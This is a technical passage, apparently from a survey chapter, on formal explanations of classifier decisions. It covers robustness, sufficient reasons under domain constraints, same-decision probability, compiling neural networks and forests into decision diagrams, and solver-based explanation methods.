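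Even within one classifier, a flip can represent very different amounts of change. An applicant whose grade average is just above the university's expectation and one whose average is far above it both need one flip to lose G. Moving a vertical stroke twelve pixels tall sideways by one pixel flips 24 pixels, although a person would hardly notice. Those 24 flips are far more than the average robustness of either digit classifier on test images, so their certificates usually do not cover such a shift.

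Robustness also depends on how the features are encoded. If a classifier represents low, normal and high blood pressure with three yes/no features, changing from high to low takes two flips, and a single flip produces a patient with no blood pressure reading or with two. Treating blood pressure as one feature with three values avoids this, and the recursion on decision diagrams still works if changing to any other value counts as one change.

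The recursion also works if each feature has a weight for how hard it is to change. Suppose gaining work experience has weight 3, passing the exam has weight 1, and becoming a first-time applicant has infinite weight because it is impossible. Two rejected applicants who each had a robustness of 1 can now have different values. The applicant with F and G can get in by passing the exam, which gives a weighted robustness of 1, while the one with E and G needs work experience, which gives 3. Someone has to choose the weights, and a poor choice makes the result less meaningful.

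### Certificates for small numerical changes

Verifiers for neural networks with numerical inputs usually certify instead that the decision stays the same for every input within a small numerical distance of the original, for example if the brightness of each pixel changes by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the verifiers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2021 use constraint solvers or optimisation to search for a counterexample. Others compute outer bounds on the network's possible outputs, which is often faster but can fail to certify a safe region if the bounds are too loose.

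The numerical guarantee covers small changes to every feature, whereas robustness covers changes of any size to a few features. Neither generally implies the other, but they can be connected when a classifier first converts a grey image to black and white. If the cutoff is 0.5 and each pixel's brightness can change by at most 0.1, only pixels with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 can flip. If there are fewer of these pixels than the robustness of the decision, no such change can alter the decision. An image with many pixels near the cutoff may fail this test even if its robustness is high.

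A certificate also applies only to the exact network that the verifier examined. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network with rounded weights may lack properties that the original had. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' SDDs for digit classifiers describe networks with step functions and prove nothing about the original smooth networks.

### Monotonicity and unused features

Robustness ignores the direction of a change, but direction often matters to the people affected. An applicant would expect that passing an exam never causes a rejection. To check this for a feature X, we condition the class formula on ¬X and on X, then look for an instance that satisfies the first formula but not the second. For G in the admissions example, the two formulas are W ∧ F ∧ E and W ∨ (F ∧ E). The first implies the second, so a better grade average never causes a rejection. Shih and colleagues note that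 checking whether a whole classifier is monotone is generally difficult for Bayesian networks, but takes quadratic time on an OBDD.

If the check fails, it produces counterexamples. In Darwiche and Hirth's case study of Scott, Robin and April, an applicant who passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, but has neither good grades nor work experience, is admitted only if they have applied before, whereas April is admitted because of being a first-time applicant.

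Shi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on all 256 input pixels of the network that distinguishes 0s from 1s. Most pixels could sway the decision in only one direction, which the researchers take as a sign that the network's behaviour is still relatively simple. Other pixels had no effect at all. Some of these were on the right and bottom borders, which no filter covered. Others were near the middle of the image and were used by only one filter in the second layer, and the SDD showed that the network's output did not depend on that filter.

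Shih, Choi and Darwiche's 2018 paper on verification includes case studies of Bayesian network classifiers for medical diagnosis and educational assessment. Monotonicity is a natural requirement in educational assessment, where one more correct answer should not turn a pass into a fail. It is less natural in medicine, because a test result that makes one disease more probable can make another less probable.

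## Explanations that allow for impossible and improbable inputs

A sufficient reason guarantees a decision for every combination of the features it leaves out, including combinations that no real applicant has. The applicant who lacks only work experience has a single sufficient reason for admission, F ∧ E ∧ G. It includes the exam result (E) because the classifier rejects anyone who has F and G but neither an exam pass nor work experience. If every applicant with a good grade average has also passed the exam, no such person exists, and the reason doesn't need E.

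Gorji and Rubin (2021) raise this objection with a medical example in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" adds nothing to "drug A".

### Reasons under constraints

A domain constraint is a formula κ that every possible instance satisfies. Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as undefined on all other instances, so its decisions on them cannot affect an explanation. A constrained reason is a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision for every possible instance with those values. If φ is the class formula, then κ → φ is true of all members of the class and all impossible instances. The constrained reasons are the prime implicants of κ → φ that the applicant satisfies.

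Suppose that every applicant with a good grade average has passed the exam, so κ is G → E. For the admissions classifier Δ, κ → Δ is equivalent to (G ∧ ¬E) ∨ Δ, whose prime implicants are G ∧ ¬E, W ∧ G, F ∧ G and W ∧ F ∧ E. No possible applicant satisfies G ∧ ¬E. For the applicant who lacks only work experience, the explanation F ∧ E ∧ G shrinks to F ∧ G.

| Positive features | Decision | Sufficient reasons without the constraint | Constrained reasons |
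|---|---|---|---|
| F, E, G | admit | F ∧ E ∧ G | F ∧ G |
| W, F, E, G | admit | W ∧ G; W ∧ F ∧ E; F ∧ E ∧ G | W ∧ G; W ∧ F ∧ E; F ∧ G |
| W, F | reject | ¬E ∧ ¬G | ¬E |
| W | reject | ¬F ∧ ¬G; ¬E ∧ ¬G | ¬F ∧ ¬G; ¬E |

Failing the exam is now enough to guarantee rejection, because anyone who fails it also has a poor grade average, and the classifier rejects every applicant with a failed exam and a poor grade average.

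Every sufficient reason contains a constrained reason, so adding a constraint never lengthens the shortest reason for a decision. Classifying impossible applicants as rejected can lengthen reasons, though it may look more natural. The class formula for admission becomes κ ∧ Δ, and the reason W ∧ G grows to W ∧ E ∧ G.

The constrained version needs no new algorithms. With OBDDs, a program negates the diagram for the constraint κ and combines it with the diagram for the classifier Δ using "or", which takes polynomial time if both diagrams use the same feature order. Every method for finding sufficient reasons then works on the resulting diagram, which represents κ → Δ. Explaining rejections requires a second diagram, for κ → ¬Δ, because this formula is not the negation of κ → Δ.

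Gorji and Rubin tried this on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries, trained on data from 6,945 patients. The data encode age as seven yes/no features, one per age group, with the constraint that exactly one is true. For one patient, the path through the tree tests five conditions. Without the constraint, the only sufficient reason has four conditions, two of which rule out the sixth and seventh age groups. With the constraint, there is also a reason with three conditions, one of which is that the patient is in the first age group. The shorter reason applies to one age group and the longer one to five, and Gorji and Rubin return both.

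Constraints can also increase the number of sufficient reasons. In a second case study, a decision tree predicted whether player X had won a game of noughts and crosses. One winning board had 8 sufficient reasons without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both marks, and 46 when the players also had to take turns.

### Superfluous reasons

A constrained reason can consist of facts that did not contribute to the decision. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that accepts anyone who meets at least two of three criteria, A, B and C. Suppose that everyone who fails C meets both A and B. Then ¬C is a constrained reason for accepting someone who meets A and B but not C, even though meeting C is what counts towards acceptance.

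*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that there can be exponentially many such reasons. For example, a classifier might look only at feature X, in a domain where X is positive exactly when at least 10 of 20 other features are. If someone is positive on every feature, X is a reason, and so is each of the 184,756 sets of ten other features.

Their remedy is to discard a reason if another one holds for strictly more possible instances, a comparison by coverage that Cooper and Bousdira later applied to fairness. In the first example, A ∧ B covers everyone whom ¬C covers and also those who meet all three criteria, so only A ∧ B remains. In the second, only X remains. The remedy can also lengthen an explanation, since for the patient with the head injury it would discard the reason with three conditions and keep the one with four.

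Comparing coverage is computationally hard. Checking whether some feature values guarantee a decision is coNP-complete for classifiers in general. Checking whether a reason also has maximal coverage is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and finding such a reason takes up to n of these checks for n features. Finding reasons under Gorji and Rubin's definition, which does not compare coverage, takes no more computation than finding ordinary sufficient reasons once the program has built κ → φ.

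Cooper and Amgoud also consider checking reasons only against a sample of instances, such as the training data. This takes polynomial time and works even if the classifier is a black box, but the explanations can contradict each other. For example, the reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal might be "it feeds its young on milk", and the reason for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal might be "it lays eggs", but a platypus does both. Exact reasons for different decisions can't conflict in this way, because any possible instance that satisfied both reasons would have to receive both decisions.

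### Where constraints come from

Some constraints hold by definition, such as those from an encoding of age groups. Others come from rules people enforce, such as university course prerequisites. When nobody has written the constraints down, a program can look for them in data.

Yu and colleagues treat each feature in turn as if it were the class to predict, and use a solver to find short if-then rules that no row of the training data breaks. In a dataset of people's incomes, for example, everyone recorded as a husband is also recorded as married. They tested this on 62 datasets, made from 24 originals by dividing numerical features into different numbers of ranges. With a limit of five conditions or values per rule, they found about 2,000 rules per dataset on average. They then used the rules as solver constraints when explaining the decisions of three kinds of classifier. The table shows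 the average size of the smallest explanations for decision lists, which are ordered sequences of if-then rules.

| Dataset | Sufficient reason, no rules | Sufficient reason, with rules | Contrastive explanation, no rules | Contrastive explanation, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| compas (recidivism) | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| lending | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
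| recidivism | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Taking constraints into account makes sufficient reasons shorter and contrastive explanations longer. Yu and colleagues prove that every contrastive explanation under constraints contains one computed without them, because a change that reverses the decision must now also lead to a possible instance. In the admissions example with G → E, consider the rejected applicant whose only positive feature is work experience. Without the constraint, a better grade average alone would reverse the decision, so the smallest necessary reason is ¬G. With the constraint, the applicant would also have to pass the exam, and the smallest necessary reasons are ¬E ∨ ¬G and ¬E ∨ ¬F. The robustness of the decision rises from 1 to 2 if we count only possible instances.

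Heuristic tools also score better when the assessment takes the rules into account. For decision lists, the share of anchors without a counterexample rose from 24 to 74 per cent when only instances that obeyed the rules counted as counterexamples. Some of the faults that earlier studies found in anchors may therefore involve inputs that never occur.

All of this depends on the rules being true. On average, each rule held for more than 99 per cent of the rows in Yu and colleagues' test data. But a rule also counts as holding for every row it does not apply to. If a rule applies to 2 per cent of people and is wrong about half of them, it still holds for 99 per cent of rows. Failures also add up across rules. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1 per cent of new people, the average new person breaks 20 of them.

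An explanation that relies on a false rule about the inputs can be wrong. The Bayesian network in the running example does not support G → E, since it gives a probability of 24 per cent to applicants with a good grade average who failed the exam. Someone who inferred the rule from a small sample would wrongly conclude that F ∧ G guarantees admission, but the classifier rejects applicants with F and G who lack both W and E.

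Yu and colleagues identify the rules each explanation relies on. Their program removes rules one at a time and puts a rule back if the explanation fails without it. A user who receives the explanation "F and G" together with the rule "a good grade average implies a passed exam" can judge whether to believe the rule, but this takes knowledge of the field.

### The probability that a decision stands

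Constraints only separate possible combinations from impossible ones, while a probability distribution can also give less weight to rare combinations. If the distribution assigns zero probability to impossible instances and positive probability to all others, a reason that holds with probability 1 is a constrained reason.

Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced the same-decision probability in 2010 for decisions made with incomplete information. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, define it for a Bayesian network with evidence e, a hypothesis d, a threshold T and a set of unobserved variables H. If the probability of d given e reaches T, the same-decision probability is

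Σₕ [P(d | e, h) ≥ T] · P(h | e),

where h ranges over the possible values of H, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. It is the probability that the decision would be the same after observing H.

Suppose the university knows only that an applicant has F and G. The probability of the positive class is 0.930, so it would admit the applicant. Learning W and E would reverse the decision only if both turned out negative, which has a probability of 0.076. The same-decision probability is therefore 0.924.

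The two numbers are close here, but they can differ greatly. Chen and colleagues describe an intrusion alarm with four sensors and a threshold of 0.55. If the two weakest sensors are positive, the probability of an intrusion is 0.60, but the same-decision probability is only 0.53 because the decision would hold only if the fourth sensor was positive too. If the two strongest sensors are positive instead, the probability of an intrusion is 0.74 and the same-decision probability is 1, since the weak sensors could never outweigh the strong ones. A decision further from the threshold isn't always safer. With other sensor strengths and a threshold of 0.5, a decision at 0.775 had a same-decision probability of 0.78, while one at 0.599 had a same-decision probability of 1. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, studies how the measure responds to changes in the threshold and applies it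 to explaining Bayesian network classifiers.

Computing the same-decision probability is PP^PP-complete, and PP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. The problem is NP-hard even for naive Bayes. Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2017), in *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks*, compute this probability by compiling the network, with its probabilities, into an SDD. They choose a vtree that splits off the observed features first, then the unobserved features, then the other variables. In two passes through the circuit, their algorithm computes the probability of the hypothesis for each complete setting of the features, compares it with the threshold, and adds up the weight of the cases in which the decision stays the same.

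They aim to choose which features to observe when observing all of them is impractical. In their example, a conference accepts a paper if the probability that it is good is at least 60 per cent. With all the evidence, it would accept only papers with two positive reviews, but the programme chair has time to read one assessment. The second reviewer's report carries the most information about quality, and the area chair's summary of the two reviews carries the least. Yet a decision based on the summary matches the decision based on all the evidence for 92 per cent of papers, compared with 90 per cent for the report.

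### Reasons that hold with probability δ

The same idea can be used to relax sufficient reasons. *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* (Yang, 2026) defines a local δ-sufficient reason as a set of an instance's features that, when fixed, keeps the decision the same with probability at least δ. When δ = 1 and every instance is possible, this is the ordinary guarantee that the decision won't change. The Anchors method uses sampling to find similar explanations.

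For the applicant who lacks only work experience, fixing F and G alone preserves the decision with probability 3/4 if the four combinations of W and E are equally probable, and with probability 0.924 under the Bayesian network's distribution. The precision of an anchor depends on the distribution in the same way.

If we also fix this applicant's lack of work experience, the probability of admission under the uniform distribution falls from 3/4 to 1/2, because admission then depends on the exam. Under the network's distribution, it falls from 0.924 to 0.243. The probability given only F ∧ G is high mostly because about 90 per cent of applicants with F and G, unlike this one, have work experience, and the classifier admits all of them.

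Exact sufficiency is monotone, since adding a fact to a set that guarantees a decision never removes the guarantee. Probabilistic sufficiency is not, because an added fact can lower the probability of the decision below δ, and this makes minimal reasons harder to find. Consider the admitted applicant with only W and G, a uniform distribution and δ = 0.6. Suppose we try to delete G, then W, then ¬F, then ¬E. Without G, the other three values keep the decision with probability 1/2, so G has to stay, and W has to stay for the same reason. We can delete ¬F and ¬E, which leaves W ∧ G. But G alone keeps the decision with probability 5/8, so W ∧ G is not minimal.

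A second round of deletions would correct this result, but repeating single deletions doesn't always produce a minimal set. Suppose an inspection passes an item when two gauges agree, and each gauge independently reads high for one item in ten. For an item with two high readings, fixing both readings guarantees a pass, while fixing only one gives a pass probability of 0.1. Fixing neither gives 0.82, since most items have two low readings. With δ = 0.8, deleting either reading alone fails, yet the empty set meets the threshold. Confirming that a set is minimal may therefore require examining many of its subsets.

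Yang lists several results, including that finding local probabilistic reasons is NP-hard even for decision trees, where finding an exact sufficient reason is easy. Yang attributes these results to a colleague, X. Huang, and his collaborators, and describes them as preliminary.

Compilation can make it fast to check one set of features, but one must still search through the subsets. With an OBDD for a naive Bayes classifier, the counting passes used earlier also compute the probability that the decision stays the same when a set of features is fixed, under either the uniform distribution or the network's own. Other distributions can be represented by a probabilistic circuit, a circuit of sums and products that outputs the probability of an instance. Yang reports that computing the probability of the same decision is then tractable if the probabilistic circuit and the classifier's circuit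 follow the same vtree, or if the classifier is a decision tree or forest.

### Global probabilistic reasons

A global δ-sufficient reason is a set of features, chosen once for the classifier, that fixes decisions with probability at least δ over the distribution of inputs. One way to compute this probability is to draw a random instance, keep its values for the chosen features, redraw the others, and measure how often the decision stays the same. If p is the share of admissions among instances with the same values for the chosen features, the two decisions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². We then average this over the possible values of the chosen features.

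For the admissions classifier with a uniform distribution, the result is 0.531 if we fix nothing, 0.656 if we fix W or G alone, and 0.813 if we fix both. With δ = 0.8, W and G together therefore form a global reason, but neither is enough alone.

The global probability never falls when we add a feature. Adding one splits each group of instances into smaller groups, and the old share p is the weighted average of the new shares. Since p² + (1 − p)² is convex, its average over the smaller groups is at least its value for the whole group. The deletion method therefore works again. Yang's paper reports this monotonicity and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for global reasons, even for complex models. It also states that the global measure is supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. In the example, G adds 0.125 on its own and 0.156 once W is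 fixed.

A global reason may explain little about a particular decision. For the applicant who lacks only work experience, fixing W and G at their actual values preserves the admission decision with probability 1/4, because the classifier admits applicants with those values only if they have both F and E.

Yang's two-page paper is a research plan and reports no experiments, although its abstract announces practical methods and an evaluation on decision trees and circuits. Its timetable lists the definitions and some tractable cases as complete by September 2025 and schedules applications to large real-world datasets for 2026 and 2027.

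## How far compilation has scaled, compared with solver-based explanation

Exact compilers have handled Bayesian network classifiers with 30 to 40 features. Researchers have also compiled neural networks, and the same construction works for collections of decision trees. Solver-based explanation skips compilation and uses a general-purpose solver to compute one explanation at a time. It can handle much larger models but can be used to answer fewer questions about them.

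### Compiling a neuron

A neuron with binary inputs and a step activation outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A naive Bayes classifier decides in the same way, with log-odds as weights, so Chan and Darwiche's algorithm for compiling these classifiers into OBDDs also works for such neurons.

The neuron from the first section outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Once A and B are known, the sum depends only on C, which either adds nothing or subtracts 1.05.

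| A | B | Running total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 if C is 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 if C is 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.10 | 1 |

The two middle rows have different totals but the same continuation, so they share a C node. The finished OBDD has four nodes: one for A, two for B and one for C.

For n inputs, the algorithm's worst case is O(2^(n/2)) nodes, which is too large to be a useful bound for a neuron with a 256-pixel input. Shi and colleagues use a much smaller bound for neurons whose weights and threshold are integers. Such a neuron has an OBDD with O(nW) nodes that can be built in O(nW) time, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Once some inputs are set, their only effect on the output is through how much the remaining inputs must add to reach the threshold. With integers, this amount can take only O(W) values, so each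 of the n levels needs only O(W) nodes. For 256 weights with absolute values of at most 99, the diagram has at most about 6.5 million nodes, compared with a worst case on the order of 2¹²⁸ for arbitrary weights.

To apply this bound to real-valued weights, one multiplies them by a power of ten and drops any remaining decimals. Keeping one decimal digit turns the example into 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, with W = 35, and leaves the output unchanged for all eight inputs. Keeping none gives A − C ≥ 0, which wrongly outputs 1 in two cases, when all three inputs are 0 and when only A and C are 1. Each extra digit multiplies W, and therefore the bound, by ten. The bound is consistent with the proof that compiling naive Bayes classifiers is NP-hard, because that proof relies on number partitioning, which is hard only when the integers are very large.

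Shi and colleagues tested how precision affects single neurons that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 16 × 16 pixels. Averaged over ten neurons, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent with two. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten compilations ran out of memory. Fixed precision made it possible to compile neurons with hundreds of inputs, compared with dozens in a 2019 study by Arthur Choi and three co-authors.

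### Joining neurons into a network

The admissions classifier can be written as a network of two neurons. A hidden neuron H outputs 1 when F + E ≥ 2, and an output neuron admits the applicant when W + G + H ≥ 2. The network therefore admits the applicant when at least two of W, G and F ∧ E are true, which is the formula Δ. To compile the network, we compile the output neuron into an OBDD over W, G and H, then replace the H node with the diagram for F ∧ E. This gives the five-node diagram from the first section.

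The substitution is simple here because F and E feed only one neuron. In most networks, neurons share inputs, so the joined circuit computes the right function but is not AND-decomposable, because some of its and-gates have inputs with variables in common. The compiler therefore rebuilds the circuit as an SDD from the inputs upward, computing each gate's SDD from the SDDs of its inputs. As with computing model robustness, a long series of these steps can take exponential time.

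The networks that Shi and colleagues compiled are small by current standards. A 3 × 3 filter moves across the 16 × 16 image in steps of two pixels and produces a 7 × 7 grid. A 2 × 2 filter reduces this to a 3 × 3 grid, which feeds a single output neuron. With one filter per layer, the network has 59 neurons, each with at most nine inputs. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so the network has only 25 learned parameters.

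Compiling each neuron is easy at this size, so nearly all the difficulty is in joining them. The SDD for a network that distinguishes 0s from 1s had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 wires. The two networks for 1s and 2s in the robustness study had the same architecture but much smaller circuits, so the learned weights can change circuit size by a factor of almost 30. Shi and colleagues do not report compilation times.

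These 2020 results still appear to be the best for compiling a whole neural network over all its inputs. *BDD4BNN* (2021) handled at most 36 inputs when it had to cover every possible image. Shi and colleagues probably managed 256 because their filters limit each neuron to a few neighbouring pixels.

### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, and outputs the class that most of the trees choose. The admissions classifier is also a random forest. One tree tests only W, another tests only G, and the third tests F and then E and votes yes if both are positive. Two yes votes are enough for admission, which again gives Δ.

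A forest can therefore be compiled like a neural network. Each tree becomes a circuit with one or-gate and two and-gates per test. The majority rule is a neuron that gives every tree a weight of 1, so for m trees it has an OBDD with at most m(m + 1)/2 nodes that counts the yes votes. The compiler then replaces each vote with the circuit for its tree and rebuilds the result as an SDD. A numerical feature needs one interval for every gap between cut points, and a forest pools the cut points of all its trees, so a single feature may have hundreds of intervals.

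The last step can take exponential time, and no method is likely to avoid this. Any disjunction of m terms can be turned into a forest with one tree per term, which votes yes when the term is true, and m − 1 trees that always vote yes. The forest has 2m − 1 trees and needs m yes votes, so it outputs yes exactly when at least one term is true. Checking whether it always outputs yes is therefore the same as checking whether the disjunction is always true, which is coNP-complete. This check takes linear time on an SDD, so a polynomial-time compiler would imply that P equals NP. Reducing the precision of the weights helps for a single neuron, but it does not help here because every vote already has a weight of 1.

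A boosted-tree classifier adds up the scores of the leaves that an instance reaches, one per tree, and decides by the sign of the total. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, but if the scores are whole numbers between −100 and 100, the total can take only 20,001 values. A compiler can merge combinations with the same running total, as it does for naive Bayes. But it still needs a formula for which instances reach each total, and these formulas can become very large when the trees share features.

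### Asking a solver for one reason

The deletion method described earlier does not need a compiled circuit. In their 2019 paper on abduction, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva run its tests with a solver, which works from a logical description of the classifier. The program frees each feature in turn and uses the solver to search for an input that has all the values still fixed but gets a different decision. The feature stays free if the solver proves that no such input exists, and the program fixes it again if the solver finds one.

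Suppose the neuron above receives A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, so its total is 2.10 and it outputs 1. If A is free, the lowest possible total is 0.95, still above 0.52, so A can stay free. If B is freed as well, the solver finds the input A = 0, B = 0, with a total of 0, so B must be fixed again. If C is freed instead, the solver finds A = 0, C = 1, with a total of −0.10, so C must be fixed too. The sufficient reason is B = 1 and C = 0. Finding it takes only three queries, one per feature, because exact sufficiency is monotone.

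The choice of solver depends on the classifier. A satisfiability (SAT) solver handles yes/no variables, and an SMT solver also handles arithmetic. The 2026 paper *Beyond Explaining Predictions* describes boosted trees with formulas over real numbers. Also for boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues use a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the solution with the greatest total weight. With some feature values fixed, the solver finds the greatest lead a rival class can reach over the predicted class. If that lead is negative, the fixed values guarantee the decision.

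Most modern neural networks use variants of the ReLU instead of the step activation. The ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. An integer-programming solver can represent each ReLU with linear constraints and one yes/no variable for whether its input is positive. In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination of these variables, so its running time depends more on the number of ReLUs than on the number of weights.

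This approach is fast enough for everyday use on boosted trees. In the earlier experiments on counterfactual explanations, the median time to find a sufficient reason was well under a second.

### Questions for circuits and questions for solvers

Compiling a classifier takes a lot of computation up front, but each question then takes one or a few passes through the circuit. A solver can start immediately but needs a new set of queries for every instance.

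| Task | Compiled circuit | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | one pass per feature | one query per feature |
| Robustness of one decision | one pass | a few queries |
| All sufficient reasons for a decision | one reason circuit, in linear time | one reason at a time |
| Share of instances in a class | one pass | requires a separate counting program |
| Changes in the classifier's score | not possible, since the circuit stores only decisions | possible |
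| Numerical features | only after division into ranges | possible |

The rows on counting reflect a difference in computational complexity. A satisfiability solver answers questions in the class NP, such as whether any input has a certain property. Whether more than half of all inputs have it is a question in the class PP, which contains NP and is probably much larger. Shi and colleagues conclude that solvers will always scale further, while compilation supports more powerful analyses. For example, they used the SDD of a digit classifier to compute how often each of the 256 pixels is white among all possible images the network labels as a 1. This takes time linear in the circuit's size, while checking the images one by one would require running the network 2²⁵⁶ times.

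A solver can list all the reasons for a decision using the duality between sufficient and necessary reasons. It chooses a smallest set of feature values that overlaps with every necessary reason found so far, and tests whether the set guarantees the decision. If it does, the set is a sufficient reason. If not, the solver finds a counterexample and derives a new necessary reason from it. This method works well when a decision has a few dozen reasons, but not when it has more than a million, as in the degree requirements example.

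Solvers have an advantage when the score matters as well as the decision. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out that a sufficient reason guarantees only the class. In the admissions example, F ∧ E ∧ G guarantees admission, but the probability behind the decision is 0.6105 for an applicant without work experience and 0.9971 for one with it. A compiled circuit for Δ contains neither number. A solver that works with the classifier's arithmetic can search for facts that keep the score above a chosen level.

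### Which classifiers are easy to explain

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that finding one sufficient reason is tractable for some families of classifiers but hard for random forests and neural networks. In the table, which breaks this down by task, "fast" means polynomial time and "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

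| Classifier | Testing whether some values guarantee the decision | Finding a shortest sufficient reason | Counting the instances in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes or a single neuron | fast | fast | hard, but fast for small whole-number weights |
| Decision tree | fast | hard | fast |
| Monotone classifier | fast | hard | hard |
| d-DNNF circuit | fast | hard | fast |
| Random forest, boosted trees or neural network | hard | hard | hard |

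When the first task is fast, so is finding one sufficient reason by deletion.

For a neuron, the weights are enough for the first task, as they were for naive Bayes. To find a shortest reason, we free the features in order of how much each could reduce the total, smallest first, and stop when freeing the next one could reverse the decision.

For a monotone classifier, the first task takes one run, which sets every feature outside the set to negative and checks whether the result is still an admission. Shortest reasons are hard to find because a monotone classifier can be a conjunction of clauses. For an applicant who is positive on every feature, a shortest reason is then a smallest set containing a literal from every clause, and finding such a set is NP-hard.

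On a d-DNNF circuit, the counting test for implicants solves the first task. Finding shortest reasons is at least as hard for d-DNNF circuits as for decision trees, because every decision tree can be converted into a d-DNNF circuit in linear time.

For random forests, the construction with m − 1 extra trees shows that checking whether a set of values guarantees a decision is hard, because the forest always votes yes exactly when the empty set guarantees yes. Boosted trees and neural networks can represent the same disjunction, so the task is hard for them too. For neural networks in general, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding a shortest reason is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

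Neural additive models are easier to explain than general neural networks. Each feature passes through its own small network and the model adds up the outputs, so the features contribute separately, as in naive Bayes. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this separation to reduce the number of solver queries for a shortest reason from exponential to logarithmic, and each query involves a network with only one input. The advantage shrinks when the model also contains terms for groups of features. Finding a shortest reason is then again hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if each group has at most a fixed number of features.

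### Neural networks since 2025

The neural networks that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva explained in 2019 were small, but their explanations held for every possible input. Recent work uses the neural network verifiers mentioned in the section on robustness, and can explain much larger networks because its guarantee is weaker. In this work, a set of pixels is sufficient if the decision stays the same whenever those pixels are fixed and every other pixel changes by at most a small share ε of the brightness range. The explanation doesn't cover inputs further away. If no change of up to ε alters the network's decision, the explanation contains no pixels.

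*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a verifier bounds a network's outputs, using a network with three inputs between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. If only the first input may vary, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so fixing the second and third inputs at 1 guarantees the decision.

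One method speeds up the tests by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network gives wider ranges that always contain the true ones, so a guarantee for it also holds for the original network.

| Fixed inputs | Network | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | all three hidden neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | guaranteed |
| third | all three hidden neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
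| third | two hidden neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | guaranteed |

When the ranges overlap, the program looks for a real counterexample in the original network. If it finds none, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

On images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the method took 122 seconds per explanation, compared with 208 seconds for the deletion method on the full network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it took 20 minutes instead of 31, and on traffic signs 2.8 hours instead of 6.5. Bassan and colleagues also tested whether the sets of pixels chosen by the Anchors tool kept the decision fixed within the same small region, and found that they did for 25 per cent of the digits, 3 per cent of the photographs and 17 per cent of the signs. Anchors aims for high probability rather than certainty, and it took about a second or less per image.

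Another way to save time is to free many pixels at once. Pixels that can each be freed separately can't always be freed together. In the admissions classifier, for example, the applicant who is positive on everything can lose any one feature and still be admitted, but not any two. Boumazouza and colleagues use a verifier to calculate the most each pixel could add to a rival class's lead. A set of pixels can be freed together if the sum of these amounts stays within the limit for every rival.

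In their example, the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20, and three pixels have costs of (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). The program starts with the third pixel, which uses the smallest share of its tightest budget. It can then add the first, for a total of (5, 11). Adding the second would bring the first rival's total to 12, over its budget of 10, so that pixel stays fixed for now. The program then recomputes the costs, which have often fallen because fewer pixels can still vary.

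Boumazouza and colleagues compared this with VeriX+, the leading program that applies the deletion method to neural networks. The table shows average results for images whose decisions were not already stable.

| Network | VeriX+, features | VeriX+, seconds | FAME, features | FAME, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
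| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Its explanations are minimal only relative to its approximate verifier, but they can be shorter than those of VeriX+ because the length of a minimal explanation depends on the order in which features are deleted. Guaranteeing minimality requires an exact verifier. For the convolutional network on signs, using one raised the time from 7 to 138 seconds and did not shorten the explanations.

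These networks are tiny. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a CIFAR-10 network with a little over 100,000 parameters and residual connections, which let a signal bypass some layers. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture.

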